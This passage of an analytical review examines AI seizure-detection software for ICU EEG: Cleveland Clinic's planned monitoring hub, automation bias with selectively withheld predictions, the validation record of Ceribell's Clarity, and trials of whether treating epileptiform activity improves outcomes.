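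Cleveland Clinic plans a central hub, due to open in early 2027, in which software from the start-up Piramidal watches every monitored bed. When the software detects a seizure or an important change, it moves that patient's EEG to a large screen, where a technologist confirms or reclassifies the event and decides whether to alert the treating team. The programme's director, Imad Najm, expects clinicians to move from doing the primary analysis to verifying the software's. The hospital projects that a review that now takes two to three hours will take 10 to 15 minutes.

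When staff see only flagged events, they can remove false alarms but can't recover missed seizures. If the program flags 90% of seizures and the technologist confirms 90% of those, the team learns of 81% of seizures. Cleveland Clinic reported about 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity from its pilot on past recordings, but it described the specificity as nine in ten flags being correct. That describes positive predictive value, which would fall in a unit where seizures are rarer than in the pilot.

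A hospital that reviews only flagged segments therefore needs another way to find what the program misses, such as having an expert read a random sample of unflagged segments. The sample has to be large. If an expert checks 300 segments and finds no seizures, as many as 1% of unflagged segments could still contain one, which over a day would be about 86 segments, or 14 minutes of missed seizure. Sampling more heavily from segments just below the program's threshold would probably find more misses for the same effort.

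The opposite arrangement uses the program to screen out normal recordings. *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* (2026) proposes that programs prescreen EEGs in the community and pass selected cases to experts, and it judges current systems particularly suited to recognising recordings free of epileptiform abnormalities. This approach suits routine EEG, where many recordings are normal, but it suits intensive care less well because recordings there are seldom normal. A run of "other" labels from a six-way classifier also doesn't mean the EEG is normal.

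### Deferring when the program is unsure

A program can also withhold its answer when it is uncertain and leave the decision to a person, which is called deferral or selective prediction. Developers who estimate its benefit usually assume that people who receive no answer will behave as they would without the program. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians who treat patients in hospital.

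Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They read the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all the AI's predictions or only some, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. The table shows the results on decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong or otherwise due to be withheld.

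| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding bad predictions stopped the overtreatment but did not reduce missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction about a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, or that the predictions still shown came more easily to mind. Compared with working without AI, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by two points among those who had, although the study was too small for a formal test of this difference.

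If EEG readers respond in the same way, showing them "uncertain" could lead them to miss seizures. Showing the probabilities instead, such as a 40% chance of seizure, might avoid that, but it would need the same kind of test. The experiment also made deferral look better than it would be in practice, because the researchers knew the right answers and could withhold every wrong prediction. A program in clinical use has to estimate when it is wrong, usually from its own probabilities.

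### Doubt that experts share, and recordings unlike the training data

Those probabilities are a good guide to one reason for doubt, that experts would disagree about the segment. A classifier is trained to match the experts' votes, so when they split evenly on a familiar type of segment, it learns to split its probability too. Jing and colleagues found that SPaRCNet's uncertainty was highest where the expert labels were most haphazard.

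Passing such a segment to one expert achieves little, because a single vote on a close case often differs from the majority's. Clinicians can learn more from information the voters didn't have, such as a longer stretch of EEG, an examination for subtle twitching, or the patient's response to a trial of antiseizure medication.

A program can also be wrong because the input is unlike anything in its training data. No expert voted on anything similar, so the training never told the program how uncertain to be. The softmax step makes this worse, because it depends only on the differences between the six totals. If GPD has a total of 6 and the others have 0, the probability of GPD is

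e⁶ / (e⁶ + 5) ≈ 0.99

If GPD has a score of −14 and the others −20, the probability of GPD is also 0.99. A segment that strongly resembles GPD can therefore receive the same confident label as one that barely resembles any class but is slightly closer to GPD than to the rest. The six probabilities must add up to 1, and none of them is for segments unlike anything in the training data.

Handing over to a person makes sense for the segments that Nascimento and Westover call "corner cases", which include seizures with an unusual shape or evolution and artefacts that mimic seizures. An experienced reader can reason about them from knowledge of physiology, whereas a classifier has few or no examples to learn from. But a deferral rule based on the classifier's probabilities may never send them to a person, because the classifier can be confident and wrong.

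Detecting unfamiliar input takes a separate measurement, such as the distance from a segment to the nearest training examples. ProtoPMed-EEG already computes something close to this and shows it on screen, as scores for a segment's similarity to prototypes. The program has little basis for judging a segment with low similarity to all 45 prototypes, but nobody has yet shown that a low score reliably identifies its confident mistakes. A detector can also be too sensitive. Zare's probe could tell two EEG datasets apart perfectly, but a warning that fires on every recording from a new hospital would not help clinicians decide which segments to distrust.

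### Artefact and unreadable EEG

Artefact is the most common form of unfamiliar input, and none of the six labels is reserved for it. SPaRCNet's raters used "other" both for normal EEG and for segments that were too noisy to classify. If they could still see one of the five patterns through the artefact, they labelled the segment with that pattern. A classifier trained on these labels can therefore learn to ignore some interference, but an hour of "other" may mean either that the patient had no seizures or that an electrode fell off.

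This can distort the seizure burden. Suppose half of an hour is unreadable and the patient seizes for 10 of the 30 readable minutes. A program that counts the unreadable half as seizure-free reports a burden of 17%, just under the 20% the ACNS requires for status epilepticus. Measured over the readable half, the burden is 33%. The display should therefore show how much of each hour the program could read.

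### Who answers at night

An alarm is only useful if someone can judge it and act on it. After hours, most of the surveyed US epilepsy centres rely on a single attending physician. Cleveland Clinic's hub would put a technologist between the program and the doctor, but it would connect hundreds of beds. At ten flags per patient per day, 200 beds would produce a flag every 43 seconds. One person could not check them all carefully, and Rosbach and colleagues' experiment suggests that bad advice does more harm when readers are hurried.

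A smaller hospital with nobody on site who can read an EEG can decide in advance which alarms justify treatment before an expert review. *AI-Based Detection of Seizure and Nonconvulsive Status Epilepticus in a Community Hospital* describes a protocol for a bedside device that estimates the seizure burden over five minutes. If the estimate is 90% or more and clinical suspicion is high, staff treat the patient and escalate the case to neurology. Otherwise, they request an urgent or routine EEG review. Requiring both conditions protects patients from unnecessary drugs, but nonconvulsive seizures often cause few outward signs, so some patients who need treatment will wait for the review.

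Barnett and colleagues propose that ProtoPMed-EEG act as an "interim consultant" where no neurologist is available around the clock, with nurses and residents comparing the patient's EEG with the prototypes. In their study, similar users' error rate on segments that experts found fairly clear fell from 53% alone to 29% with the program's help. That is probably good enough for deciding whom to call, but not for starting an anaesthetic.

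Even when a specialist is on call, patients usually depend on a single reader, whose threshold may be far from the typical one. Alsherbini and colleagues, some of whom work for the maker of a detection device, suggest using a consistent algorithm to identify readings that fall outside the norm. At night, a hospital could ask for a second reader only when the program and the specialist disagree. This would not catch the mistakes that both make, and automation bias would add to those unless the specialist read the EEG before seeing the program's answer.

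## Studies of bedside detection devices in use

The six-way classifiers have mostly stayed in research, but hospitals have used a simpler bedside detector, Clarity, for several years. Clarity runs on Ceribell's ten-electrode headband. It estimates how much of the last five minutes was seizure and raises an alert when the share is very high, but it doesn't name patterns. Its developers want it to guide staff when nobody is available to read the EEG, which is common. *Only 27% of US hospitals can run an EEG. Epitel raised $26m* (Dina, 2026) cites a 2023 study that found EEG capacity in only 27% of US hospitals.

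### From ten-second windows to an alert

The headband gives eight channels, four on each side of the head, and a handheld recorder sends the signal to a remote server. Kamousi, Karunakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care*, describe what Clarity does there:

1. It cuts the recording into ten-second windows. For each one it measures the power in each frequency band, the size and shape of the waves, how regular they are and how closely the channels resemble one another.
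2. It labels each window "seizure" or "not seizure", without a probability.
3. It computes the seizure burden, the percentage of the last 30 windows (five minutes) with the label "seizure", and updates it every ten seconds.
4. If the burden reaches 90%, or 27 of the 30 windows, it alerts bedside staff to possible status epilepticus.

The alert therefore can't sound until a seizure has lasted four and a half minutes, and the detector can miss only three windows in 30. If a detector recognised 85% of the windows in an unbroken seizure and missed the rest at random, it would reach 27 in only about a third of five-minute stretches, though a long seizure would give it many chances. The same rule stops scattered false flags from setting off an alert.

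### The first validation

Kamousi and colleagues ran Clarity on 353 recordings, totaling 1,052 hours, from adults at six US hospitals. At least two fellowship-trained neurologists read each recording without seeing Clarity's output or any clinical information. If they disagreed, more readers joined until a majority agreed. The panel found status epilepticus in nine recordings, shorter seizures in eight, highly epileptiform patterns (which include periodic discharges and LRDA) in 87, and normal or slow activity in 249.

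The highest burden that Clarity reported during a recording counted as its answer:

| Burden threshold | Published sensitivity | Share of all 17 recordings with seizures | Specificity | False detections per day of recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% (9 of 9) | 53% | 93.0% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 100% (12 of 12) | 71% | 82.4% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 88% (15 of 17) | 88% | 59.5% | 7.4 |

The published sensitivity seems to fall as the threshold gets easier to reach, which is impossible for a fixed set of patients. The denominator changes because Kamousi and colleagues apparently counted, at each threshold, only patients whose seizures lasted long enough to reach it. This is a fair test of whether Clarity does what its developers designed it to do. The third column is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a patient has had any seizure.

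There were also only nine cases of status epilepticus. Clarity detected all nine, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 66%. It reported a burden of zero throughout 179 recordings, and the panel found seizures in only two of these, both shorter than 30 seconds. Its negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are correct) was therefore 99%. But only 17 of the 353 patients had seizures, so a device that always reported zero would have reached 95%.

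Four neurologists, scored against the panel, had sensitivities for status epilepticus of 20% to 89% and specificities of 94% to 99%. Their votes counted towards the majority, so these scores are probably too high. Clarity was more sensitive than any of the four but slightly less specific. Ceribell employees were among the authors.

### Periodic discharges at every reading

Clarity has no separate output for periodic discharges or LRDA, so a recording that contains them can only show up as more or less seizure. This table gives the number of recordings at each level:

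| Highest burden reported | Status epilepticus | Shorter seizures | Highly epileptiform patterns | Normal or slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 9 | 0 | 21 | 3 |
| 50–89% | 0 | 3 | 21 | 15 |
| 10–49% | 0 | 3 | 20 | 56 |
| 1–9% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 18 |
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 20 | 157 |

About a quarter of the recordings with highly epileptiform patterns set off the alert, and nearly another quarter had a burden of zero. The burden figure is therefore a very poor indicator of whether a patient has these patterns. Kamousi and colleagues attribute the high readings to features the patterns share with seizures, such as rhythm, sharp outlines and large amplitude. They don't report results for LPD, GPD and LRDA separately, so it is unclear which of them Clarity most often misclassifies as seizures.

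Whether these 21 alerts are mistakes depends on what staff do next. Some of the patterns fall on the ACNS's narrower ictal-interictal continuum, where a trial of antiseizure medication is often reasonable. A specialist would want to see such a recording quickly. A doctor who can't read EEG and takes the alert literally might treat the patient for status epilepticus. Patients with LPDs have a high risk of later seizures, but a burden of zero may make them seem to need no further monitoring.

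### The 1,340 recordings of December 2025

Ceribell updates Clarity about twice a year, so the 2020 results describe a version that hospitals no longer use. Parvizi, Gupta and colleagues presented *Evaluating the Performance of Clarity AI Algorithm in Measuring Seizure Burden* at the American Epilepsy Society's meeting in December 2025. The study used 1,340 adult recordings, each read by two or more experts. Ceribell funded it, and every author except Parvizi, a Stanford neurologist, worked for the company.

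By then, Clarity used the ACNS criteria for status epilepticus (ten continuous minutes of seizure, or a seizure burden of at least 20% in any hour) in addition to the 90% rule. It identified 24 of 25 cases, a sensitivity of 96% (roughly 80% to 99.9%, given the small number of cases), with a specificity of 94.8%.

Clarity also raised false alerts on 69 recordings, of which 51 had highly epileptiform patterns, seven had shorter seizures, five had other abnormalities and six were normal or slow. The positive predictive value, which the abstract doesn't report, was 24 of 93, or 26%. The alert went off for 51 of the 210 recordings with highly epileptiform patterns, or 24%, the same proportion as in 2020. Five years of updates had apparently not improved Clarity's ability to separate these patterns from status epilepticus, although the newer alert rule also gives the patterns more chances to trigger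 an alert.

Lower readings became more informative in version 8. *Accuracy of Seizure Burden Monitoring and Detection of Status Epilepticus*, by the same authors, reports results for that version, apparently from the same recordings. A threshold of 10% burden detected 88.2% of recordings with any seizure, as in 2020, but specificity rose from 60% to 86.1%. At a threshold of 1%, sensitivity was 96.1%, missing three of the 76 recordings with seizures, and specificity was 74.0%.

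Both abstracts emphasise a negative predictive value of 99.9% for status epilepticus. Only 25 of the 1,340 patients had the condition, so a device that never raised an alert would have scored 98.1%.

This dataset seems to include the 604 recordings in which Alsherbini and colleagues studied expert disagreement, since the abstract describes a subset of that size with the same level of agreement. The two studies therefore aren't independent confirmation of each other. Version 7 raised 43 alerts in the 604 recordings, seven of them for status epilepticus by majority vote. Alsherbini and colleagues argue that 34 of the other 36 weren't false alarms in any clinically meaningful sense, because those EEGs were abnormal. The argument is reasonable for the 17 recordings with highly epileptiform patterns and the three with short seizures, but weaker for the 13 with significant slowing, which is common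 in critically ill patients and doesn't call for antiseizure drugs.

### What independent readers found

Independent researchers have reported much lower sensitivity. Sheikh and colleagues' AccuRASE study covered every clinical recording made with the headband at three hospitals in the Yale system between November 2019 and February 2021, according to Physician's Weekly. Three readers who couldn't see Clarity's results set the reference by two-thirds agreement. Practical Neurology's *Rapid Response EEG Shows Class II Evidence for Reliably Detecting Status Epilepticus* (2025) gives the results for the first two hours but names no funder:

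| Burden threshold | Target | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | Status epilepticus | 43% (10–82) | 97% | 33% |
| Over 90% | Status or possible status | 29% (13–51) | 99% | 78% |
| Over 10% | Status epilepticus | 86% (42–100) | 79% | 11% |
| Over 10% | Status or possible status | 88% (68–97) | 84% | 39% |

With 235 recordings, these percentages are consistent with seven cases of status epilepticus, of which three were detected at the 90% threshold. The article's title calls the device reliable, which is fair for the 10% threshold as a screening test but not for the threshold that triggers the alert.

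Different definitions of status epilepticus probably explain part of the gap from Ceribell's results. The 2020 validation defined it as one long seizure, the pattern the 90% rule is designed to detect. Under the ACNS definition, 12 minutes of seizure scattered through an hour are enough, even if no five-minute stretch comes near 90%. Ceribell has since added an hourly rule that should catch such cases, but no independent group has yet reported on it at this scale.

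*Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care*, a review, says that the Yale study used version 6. It also describes a test of that version on 665 recordings from 11 hospitals, in which the newer software raised 17 false alerts. The previous version's reported positive predictive value of 32% implies about 40 on the same recordings. Put together, the studies of the status alert look like this, with some counts worked back from percentages:

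| Study | Recordings | Status cases found | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamousi and colleagues | 353 | 9 of 9 | 24 | 27% |
| Version 6, in *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care* | 665 | 19 of 20 | 17 | 53% |
| AccuRASE, in Practical Neurology | 235 | 3 of 7 | 6 | 33% |
| Alsherbini and colleagues, version 7 | 604 | 7 of 8 | 36 | 16% |
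| Parvizi and colleagues, 2025 | 1,340 | 24 of 25 | 69 | 26% |

Specificity was between 93% and 97% in all five studies. In four of them, most alerts were for something other than status epilepticus, because the condition was rare in these recordings, at 1% to 3%.

The most worrying result comes from *Automated Seizure Detection in Patients with Cardiac Arrest* (Villamar, Ayub and Koenig, 2023), which covered all 21 patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest who had a headband recording at Kent Hospital in Rhode Island over about nine months. Four had multiple seizures, and two of these had status epilepticus. Clarity reported a seizure burden of 0% throughout all four recordings. Villamar and colleagues conclude that a qualified person must read every recording promptly, whatever Clarity reports. The American Academy of Neurology's disclosures (2023) for a conference presentation of the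 work list no tie between its authors and Ceribell.

Clarity's developers replied in *Gaining Clarity on the Claritɣ Algorithm* (Parvizi, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023). They say Clarity measures the load of seizure activity and isn't a tool for finding every brief seizure. They also say that shivering, equipment artefact and low-amplitude seizures make EEGs hard to read after cardiac arrest. According to them, Clarity worked well in hundreds of other cases at the hospital, and version 6 did better on two of the missed recordings.

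The first point is a good answer for brief seizures, but two of the four patients had status epilepticus, which Clarity is meant to detect. The second is plausible, and it implies that the device should carry a specific warning for these patients, for whom guidelines recommend urgent EEG. The developers say they retrain Clarity on missed cases that users send in, so its improvement on known failures is weak evidence of how it would perform on new patients. Four patients are too few to estimate sensitivity, but if Clarity detected 90% of such cases, it would miss all four only about once in 10,000 times.

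In *Utility of Rapid-Response EEG's Seizure Detection Algorithm*, Sheikh, Haynes and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 83 headband recordings at a community hospital without neurologists in Tappahannock, Virginia. The study had no outside funding. Only six patients had seizures, and at least 39 were awake and in their usual mental state when staff applied the headband. High-amplitude slow background waves set off false alerts at the 90% threshold, and blinking, chewing and poor electrode contact produced false readings between 20% and 90%. Sheikh and colleagues plan to change the order form so that doctors choose higher-risk patients, and to teach the staff who order the test.

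### Reports from users

*One-year Summary of Real-world Feedback Cases* (Alsherbini, Puranik and colleagues, 2024), which Ceribell funded, describes 233 recordings that customers submitted to the company between April 2023 and April 2024 because they disagreed with Clarity's results. Customers made over 50,000 recordings in that time. An expert reviewed each case and found 71 false alerts for status epilepticus, seven missed cases of status and 14 missed seizures. A newer version of Clarity cut each of these counts by about half or more, though 25 of the 233 recordings had been used to train the algorithm.

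The 233 disagreements in 50,000 recordings, which the abstract presents as a small number, mostly reflect how seldom people report them. At version 6's specificity of 97%, 50,000 recordings would produce about 1,500 false alerts, and the 71 confirmed false alerts are about one in twenty of that number. Missed seizures probably go unreported even more often, because someone has to read a recording that Clarity has marked as clear, notice the seizure and report it.

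In the validation studies, by contrast, experts read every recording, including those without an alert. They can therefore measure missed seizures, but only those visible in the headband's eight channels. The headband doesn't cover the top of the head, so neither Clarity nor a panel reading the same recording can detect a seizure confined there, and it isn't counted as a miss. Kamousi and colleagues acknowledge this gap but cite earlier research suggesting that it matters little in critical care.

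*Comparing Seizures Captured by Rapid Response EEG and Conventional EEG Recordings* examined 19 patients who were recorded with both the headband and a full set of electrodes and had seizures on at least one of them. Nine had similar seizures on both systems, and the other ten had seizures on only one. Differences in timing complicate the comparison. In the five of the nine patients with both start times on record, the conventional EEG began 0.7 to 6.9 hours after the headband, long enough for a seizure to stop or for drugs to take effect.

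### Who gets a headband

All these studies include only patients for whom somebody ordered the test, and the mix varies greatly from one hospital to another. Negative predictive value is especially sensitive to it. In the Yale study, about one patient in ten had status or possible status epilepticus, and a burden of 10% or less ruled it out correctly 98% of the time. If half the patients had it and the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the figure would be

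(0.5 × 0.84) / (0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.875

so one reassuring result in eight would be wrong. Some groups do come close to this, such as the patients in Herman and colleagues' review whose convulsive status epilepticus had apparently responded to treatment, up to 48% of whom still had nonconvulsive seizures. A doctor who has just treated such a patient has good reason to use the headband and less reason than the published figures suggest to trust a low reading.

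The effect of company involvement is harder to judge. Ceribell employees took part in most of the large studies, which used recordings made with its products. Ceribell also owns the expert reviews from the 604-recording study, which limits what outsiders can recheck. The independent studies report lower sensitivity, but they were smaller, used earlier versions and in some cases studied more difficult patients. A Ceribell-funded study at a community hospital, *Real-World Performance of Clarity, an Automated Seizure Detection Algorithm*, reports a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 98.7% against a neurologist's readings, so not all company-funded studies report sensitivity near 100%. The best way to settle the question would be for researchers with no stake in the product to test the current version on consecutive recordings, with a fixed definition of status epilepticus.

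Stanford Hospital has begun a study of this kind, though one of Clarity's developers is affiliated with Stanford University. Since July 2025, hospital staff have used Clarity's burden figure to help guide overnight decisions. Lau, Sumaquero and Graber (2025) report on the first 52 recordings, 16 of them overnight, in *Bedside to Bytes*, which had no specific grant. Clarity missed no seizures overnight, and its specificity was 46% when any burden above 3.33% (more than one window in 30) counted as positive. These figures are consistent with three patients with seizures and 13 without. The highest overnight burden was 77%, so the 90% alert never went off. About seven of the 16 patients had conventional EEG after the headband recording.

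### Time to EEG, drugs and transfers

The evidence that the headband saves time is stronger than the evidence for its software. In DECIDE, an observational study at five US academic hospitals, 164 critically ill patients had rapid-response EEG for possible nonconvulsive status epilepticus. The review *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* reports that the median time to place the EEG was five minutes, compared with 239 minutes for a conventional one. It also describes a smaller study in which interpretation took an average of 23.8 minutes in ten patients with the rapid device and 126.5 minutes in 20 patients with 18 electrodes.

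The five minutes is probably the time needed to fit a headband that is already at the bedside. Five patients in the comparison above came from DECIDE, and their time to the headband recording was 0.2 to 2.5 hours, which is still a large gain.

Physicians in DECIDE also diagnosed seizures better with the device than by clinical judgement alone, with sensitivity rising from 77.8% to 100% and specificity from 63.9% to 89%. Little of this improvement can be attributed to Clarity, because bedside staff, according to Kamousi and colleagues, looked at the EEG and listened to it through a function that turns brain waves into sound. The study was also not randomised, and each physician's diagnosis with the device was informed by their earlier one without it.

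*Seizure Assessment and Forecasting With Efficient Rapid-EEG* (2024) compared how well the headband and conventional EEG predict seizures using the 2HELPS2B score. Ceribell's company summary, *SAFER-EEG Trial*, gives similar rates of missed risk over 72 hours for the headband (0.021) and conventional EEG (0.016). The study was retrospective, although it is called a trial. It also reported length of stay and recovery, which belong with the evidence on treatment.

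Another company page, Ceribell's *Clinical Data and Supporting Evidence*, cites an emergency department study in which the device changed the management of 53% of patients and sped up treatment in 21%. A change in management isn't necessarily an improvement, since stopping an unneeded drug and starting one because of a false alert both count.

Avoiding unnecessary drugs and transfers may be the main benefit for a small hospital. Parvizi and colleagues suggest that Clarity could reduce treatment given without a confirmed diagnosis, and Sheikh and colleagues hope it will help their community hospital choose which patients to transfer, but neither group measured this. A simple before-and-after comparison could be misleading. In an invented example, a hospital treats 25 of 50 suspected patients with antiseizure drugs before it buys the device. Afterwards, it tests 50 similar patients and again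 treats 25, but because testing is now easy, it also tests 50 low-risk patients and treats five. The treatment rate falls from 50% to 30%, although the device has not spared anyone a drug. To avoid this, a study would have to count all patients with suspected seizures in both periods, including those who never had an EEG.

### Other products, and Cleveland Clinic's plans

Competing products have less published evidence in acute care. For Persyst, whose software reads conventional recordings, Scheuer, Wilson and colleagues (2021) assessed the accuracy of detection algorithms alongside expert readers on a large dataset. The AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, which makes the encevis software, supplied an algorithm for Zeto's quick-to-apply device with a full set of electrodes. *Automatic Detection of Nonconvulsive Status Epilepticus and Seizure Burden Monitoring* evaluated it for use in acute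 care. The paper, which several AIT employees co-wrote, reports high agreement with expert readings and recommends use under a physician's supervision. The NeuroTrend study in *Automated Long-Term EEG Review* scored readers using the software, not the software alone.

Hospitals continue to install seizure-detection technology. Wells (2026) reports in *SSM Health Introduces Advanced Seizure Detection Technology in Southern Illinois* that SSM Health introduced it at its hospitals in the region in October 2026.

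Cleveland Clinic's project with Piramidal has received more attention but isn't yet in clinical use. *Cleveland Clinic to pilot AI brainwave monitoring in neuro ICU* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported the partnership in August 2025. A year later, in Cleveland Clinic's *Integrating AI Into EEG Evaluation and Epilepsy Care* (2026), epilepsy centre director Imad Najm answered "Not yet" when asked whether the hospital used AI to help review clinical EEGs. He hoped the US Food and Drug Administration would grant approval in the last quarter of 2026, allowing small-scale use before the planned monitoring hub opens. It seems not to have done so by early December.

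The published results are still the pilot's 90% figures. Piramidal trained the model on public EEG data, then fine-tuned it on Cleveland Clinic recordings that three senior EEG readers and three physicians had annotated. The pilot also used Cleveland Clinic recordings, so it wasn't an external validation. The hospital's account omits the number of patients and seizures, the false alarms per day, and how the model compares with individual readers.

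The 90% figures also apply only to seizures. The model can flag lateralized periodic discharges, triphasic waves and periodic discharges that occur independently in the two hemispheres, but in April 2026 the hospital was still validating the model's performance on these patterns. Najm leaves it to physicians to interpret an EEG in the context of the patient's condition, which he says the model doesn't do.

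## Whether finding and treating these patterns improves outcomes

Patients with more seizures and periodic discharges tend to leave hospital more disabled or to die there. It is much less clear whether suppressing these patterns helps, because the discharges may injure the brain or may only be a by-product of an earlier injury. Cohort studies, several of which used an algorithm to measure the activity, have estimated the strength of the association. A few randomised trials have tested whether treating the activity changes outcomes.

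### More activity, worse outcomes

Reviewing every hour of thousands of recordings by eye is impractical, so the early studies were small. Zafar, Rosenthal and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Annotation of Epileptiform Burden and Its Association with Outcomes*, developed an algorithm that labelled 11 terabytes of EEG from 1,967 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital and measured their epileptiform burden, the share of time with seizures, periodic discharges or similar patterns. A poor outcome was a score of 5 or 6 at discharge on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

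*Peak Epileptiform Activity Burden Linked to Neurologic Outcome*, from Massachusetts General Hospital, reports the burden over the first 24 hours, over the first 72 hours, and in the worst 12-hour window (the peak burden). All three measures were associated with poor outcomes, but only peak burden remained a strong predictor after adjustment for other factors. An increase in peak burden from 0 to 100% raised the probability of a poor outcome by 35%. The relationship held across the main groups of diagnoses and was strongest, at 65%, in patients who arrived with visible seizures or status epilepticus.

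A dose-response relationship like this is one of the usual signs of cause and effect, but a more badly damaged cortex could produce the same relationship by causing both more hours of discharges and a worse recovery.

*Association between functional outcomes at discharge and seizure burden*, a conference abstract, reports a similar result for Clarity's measure of seizure burden. Among 359 patients, those whose highest five-minute seizure burden exceeded 50% had 3.5 times the odds of a poor outcome compared with those who had no seizure activity (95% CI 1.5 to 8.9). If a patient with no seizure activity had a 50% chance of a poor outcome, the corresponding chance for a patient above that threshold would be 78%.

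However, in Kamousi and colleagues' validation of an earlier version, most recordings that reached a 50% burden had highly epileptiform patterns but no seizures. The raised odds may therefore come largely from patients with periodic discharges.

### Sicker brains and treated patients

Ferlini, Maenhout and colleagues (2023), in *The association between the presence and burden of periodic discharges and outcome*, monitored 92 patients with sepsis, a condition in which an infection makes the organs fail. The 23 patients with periodic discharges had a median coma score of 7 out of 15, compared with 14 for the others, and 57% of them were sedated during the EEG, compared with 25% of the others. Illness outside the brain was about equally severe in both groups. Because the patients with discharges already had worse brain function, a simple comparison of outcomes would mix the effects of that difference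 with any effect of the discharges.

Treatment distorts, in both directions, the association between the measured burden of abnormal EEG activity and outcome. A patient whose severe seizures stop quickly under an anaesthetic has a low measured burden but may still have a poor outcome, which weakens the association. A patient whose abnormal activity resists treatment gets increasing sedation, and any harm from the sedation looks like harm from the activity.

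Studies of the treatments have the same problem. Sanches, Corrêa and colleagues studied 206 patients in São Paulo (*Outcomes of patients with altered level of consciousness and abnormal electroencephalogram*, 2017). Among those with rhythmic or periodic patterns, 11 of the 19 who received anaesthetic drips died in hospital, compared with 11 of the 36 who received only antiseizure drugs. Doctors there gave anaesthetics when other drugs had failed, so the patients who received them probably had worse injuries to begin with. Antiseizure treatment as a whole made no measurable difference to disability or death. Every patient with clear seizures was treated, so there was no untreated group to compare them with.

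### Estimating the harm of untreated activity

Parikh, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of epileptiform activity on discharge outcome in critically ill patients*, tried to separate the activity from the drugs. They asked what would have happened to 995 patients at a given burden if nobody had treated them. A neural network labelled every two seconds of EEG as containing seizures, LPDs, GPDs or LRDA, or none of these. For each patient they then estimated how strongly each drug reduced the activity, using the Hill equation, a standard model of drug response:

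share of activity suppressed = Dᴺ / (Dᴺ + ED50ᴺ)

Here D is the amount of drug, ED50 is the amount that halves the activity, and N sets how steeply the response rises. Parikh and colleagues counted patients as untreated if their average dose of each drug was below a tenth of that drug's typical ED50. With N = 1, a dose of a tenth of the ED50 would suppress 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%, of the activity.

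They then matched patients who were alike in 70 characteristics, such as age and diagnosis, and in their response to drugs. An algorithm learned how much weight each characteristic deserved, and the depth of coma and the overall severity of illness came out among the most important. Comparing matched patients gave the estimated effect of the activity on the risk of a poor outcome, which in this study meant a score of 4 or more:

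| Burden in the first 24 hours of EEG | Compared with | Added risk of a poor outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Worst six-hour window 25% to under 50% | Under 25% | 8 percentage points |
| Worst six-hour window 75% or more | Under 25% | 22 points |
| Average 2% to under 10% | Under 2% | 14 points |
| Average 10% or more | Under 2% | About 18 points |

Most of the added risk appears once average burden passes 2% of the day, or about half an hour. Going from there to over 10% adds only about four percentage points. Perhaps the harm levels off quickly, or perhaps patients with almost no activity had healthier brains in some way that the matching did not account for. Parikh and colleagues advise giving priority to patients whose average burden exceeds 10% and treating more conservatively when the worst window is low.

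They consider a causal relationship highly likely, which seems too confident. To check for missed differences, three neurologists, all co-authors, reviewed the charts of three matched groups. The patients came from the same hospital and nearly the same years as Zafar and colleagues' cohort, so many were probably in both studies. The analysis also pools four patterns, so it can't show whether an hour of GPDs does as much damage as an hour of seizures.

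Even if the harm from untreated activity is estimated correctly, treatment may bring less benefit than that estimate suggests, because drugs may remove only part of the activity and have risks of their own. Parikh and colleagues cite a study of 467 patients with status epilepticus in which therapeutic coma (deep sedation to stop seizures) was associated with worse outcomes, more infections and longer stays. Doctors reserve coma for the sickest patients, so this comparison is confounded in the same way, and only random assignment can remove the confounding.

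### TELSTAR: suppressing the patterns after cardiac arrest

Ruijter, Keijzer and colleagues (2022), in *Treating rhythmic and periodic EEG patterns in comatose survivors of cardiac arrest*, ran the TELSTAR trial in 11 intensive care units in the Netherlands and Belgium. They randomly assigned 172 comatose patients with rhythmic or periodic patterns to one of two groups:

- 88 received standard care plus stepwise treatment to suppress the patterns for at least 48 hours, beginning with an antiseizure drug and a sedative, then a second of each, then a high-dose barbiturate;
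- 84 received standard care alone, which could include sedatives for ventilation or for visible muscle jerks.

The EEG patterns were suppressed for 48 consecutive hours in 56% of treated patients and 2% of controls. But three months later, 90% of the treated group and 92% of the control group were severely disabled, in a coma or dead. The confidence interval for this two-point difference runs from 7 points worse with treatment to 11 points better, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. Treated patients also spent slightly longer in intensive care (8.7 days against 7.5) and on a ventilator.

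Treating doctors knew which group each patient was in, and this may have affected when they withdrew life support. In the first 24 hours they withdrew it from 13% of controls and 2% of treated patients. If some of those controls would have recovered, the imbalance made treatment look better than it was, but treatment still showed no clear advantage.

The overall result hides a large split between types of pattern. The table gives the patients with a good outcome, and leaves out one control patient who did not consent to these analyses:

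| Patients | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 of 88 (10%) | 7 of 83 (8%) |
| GPDs | 3 of 68 (4%) | 7 of 67 (10%) |
| Any other pattern, including seizures | 6 of 20 (30%) | 0 of 16 |
| Continuous EEG background | 9 of 56 (16%) | 7 of 40 (18%) |
| Discontinuous or suppressed background | 0 of 32 | 0 of 43 |

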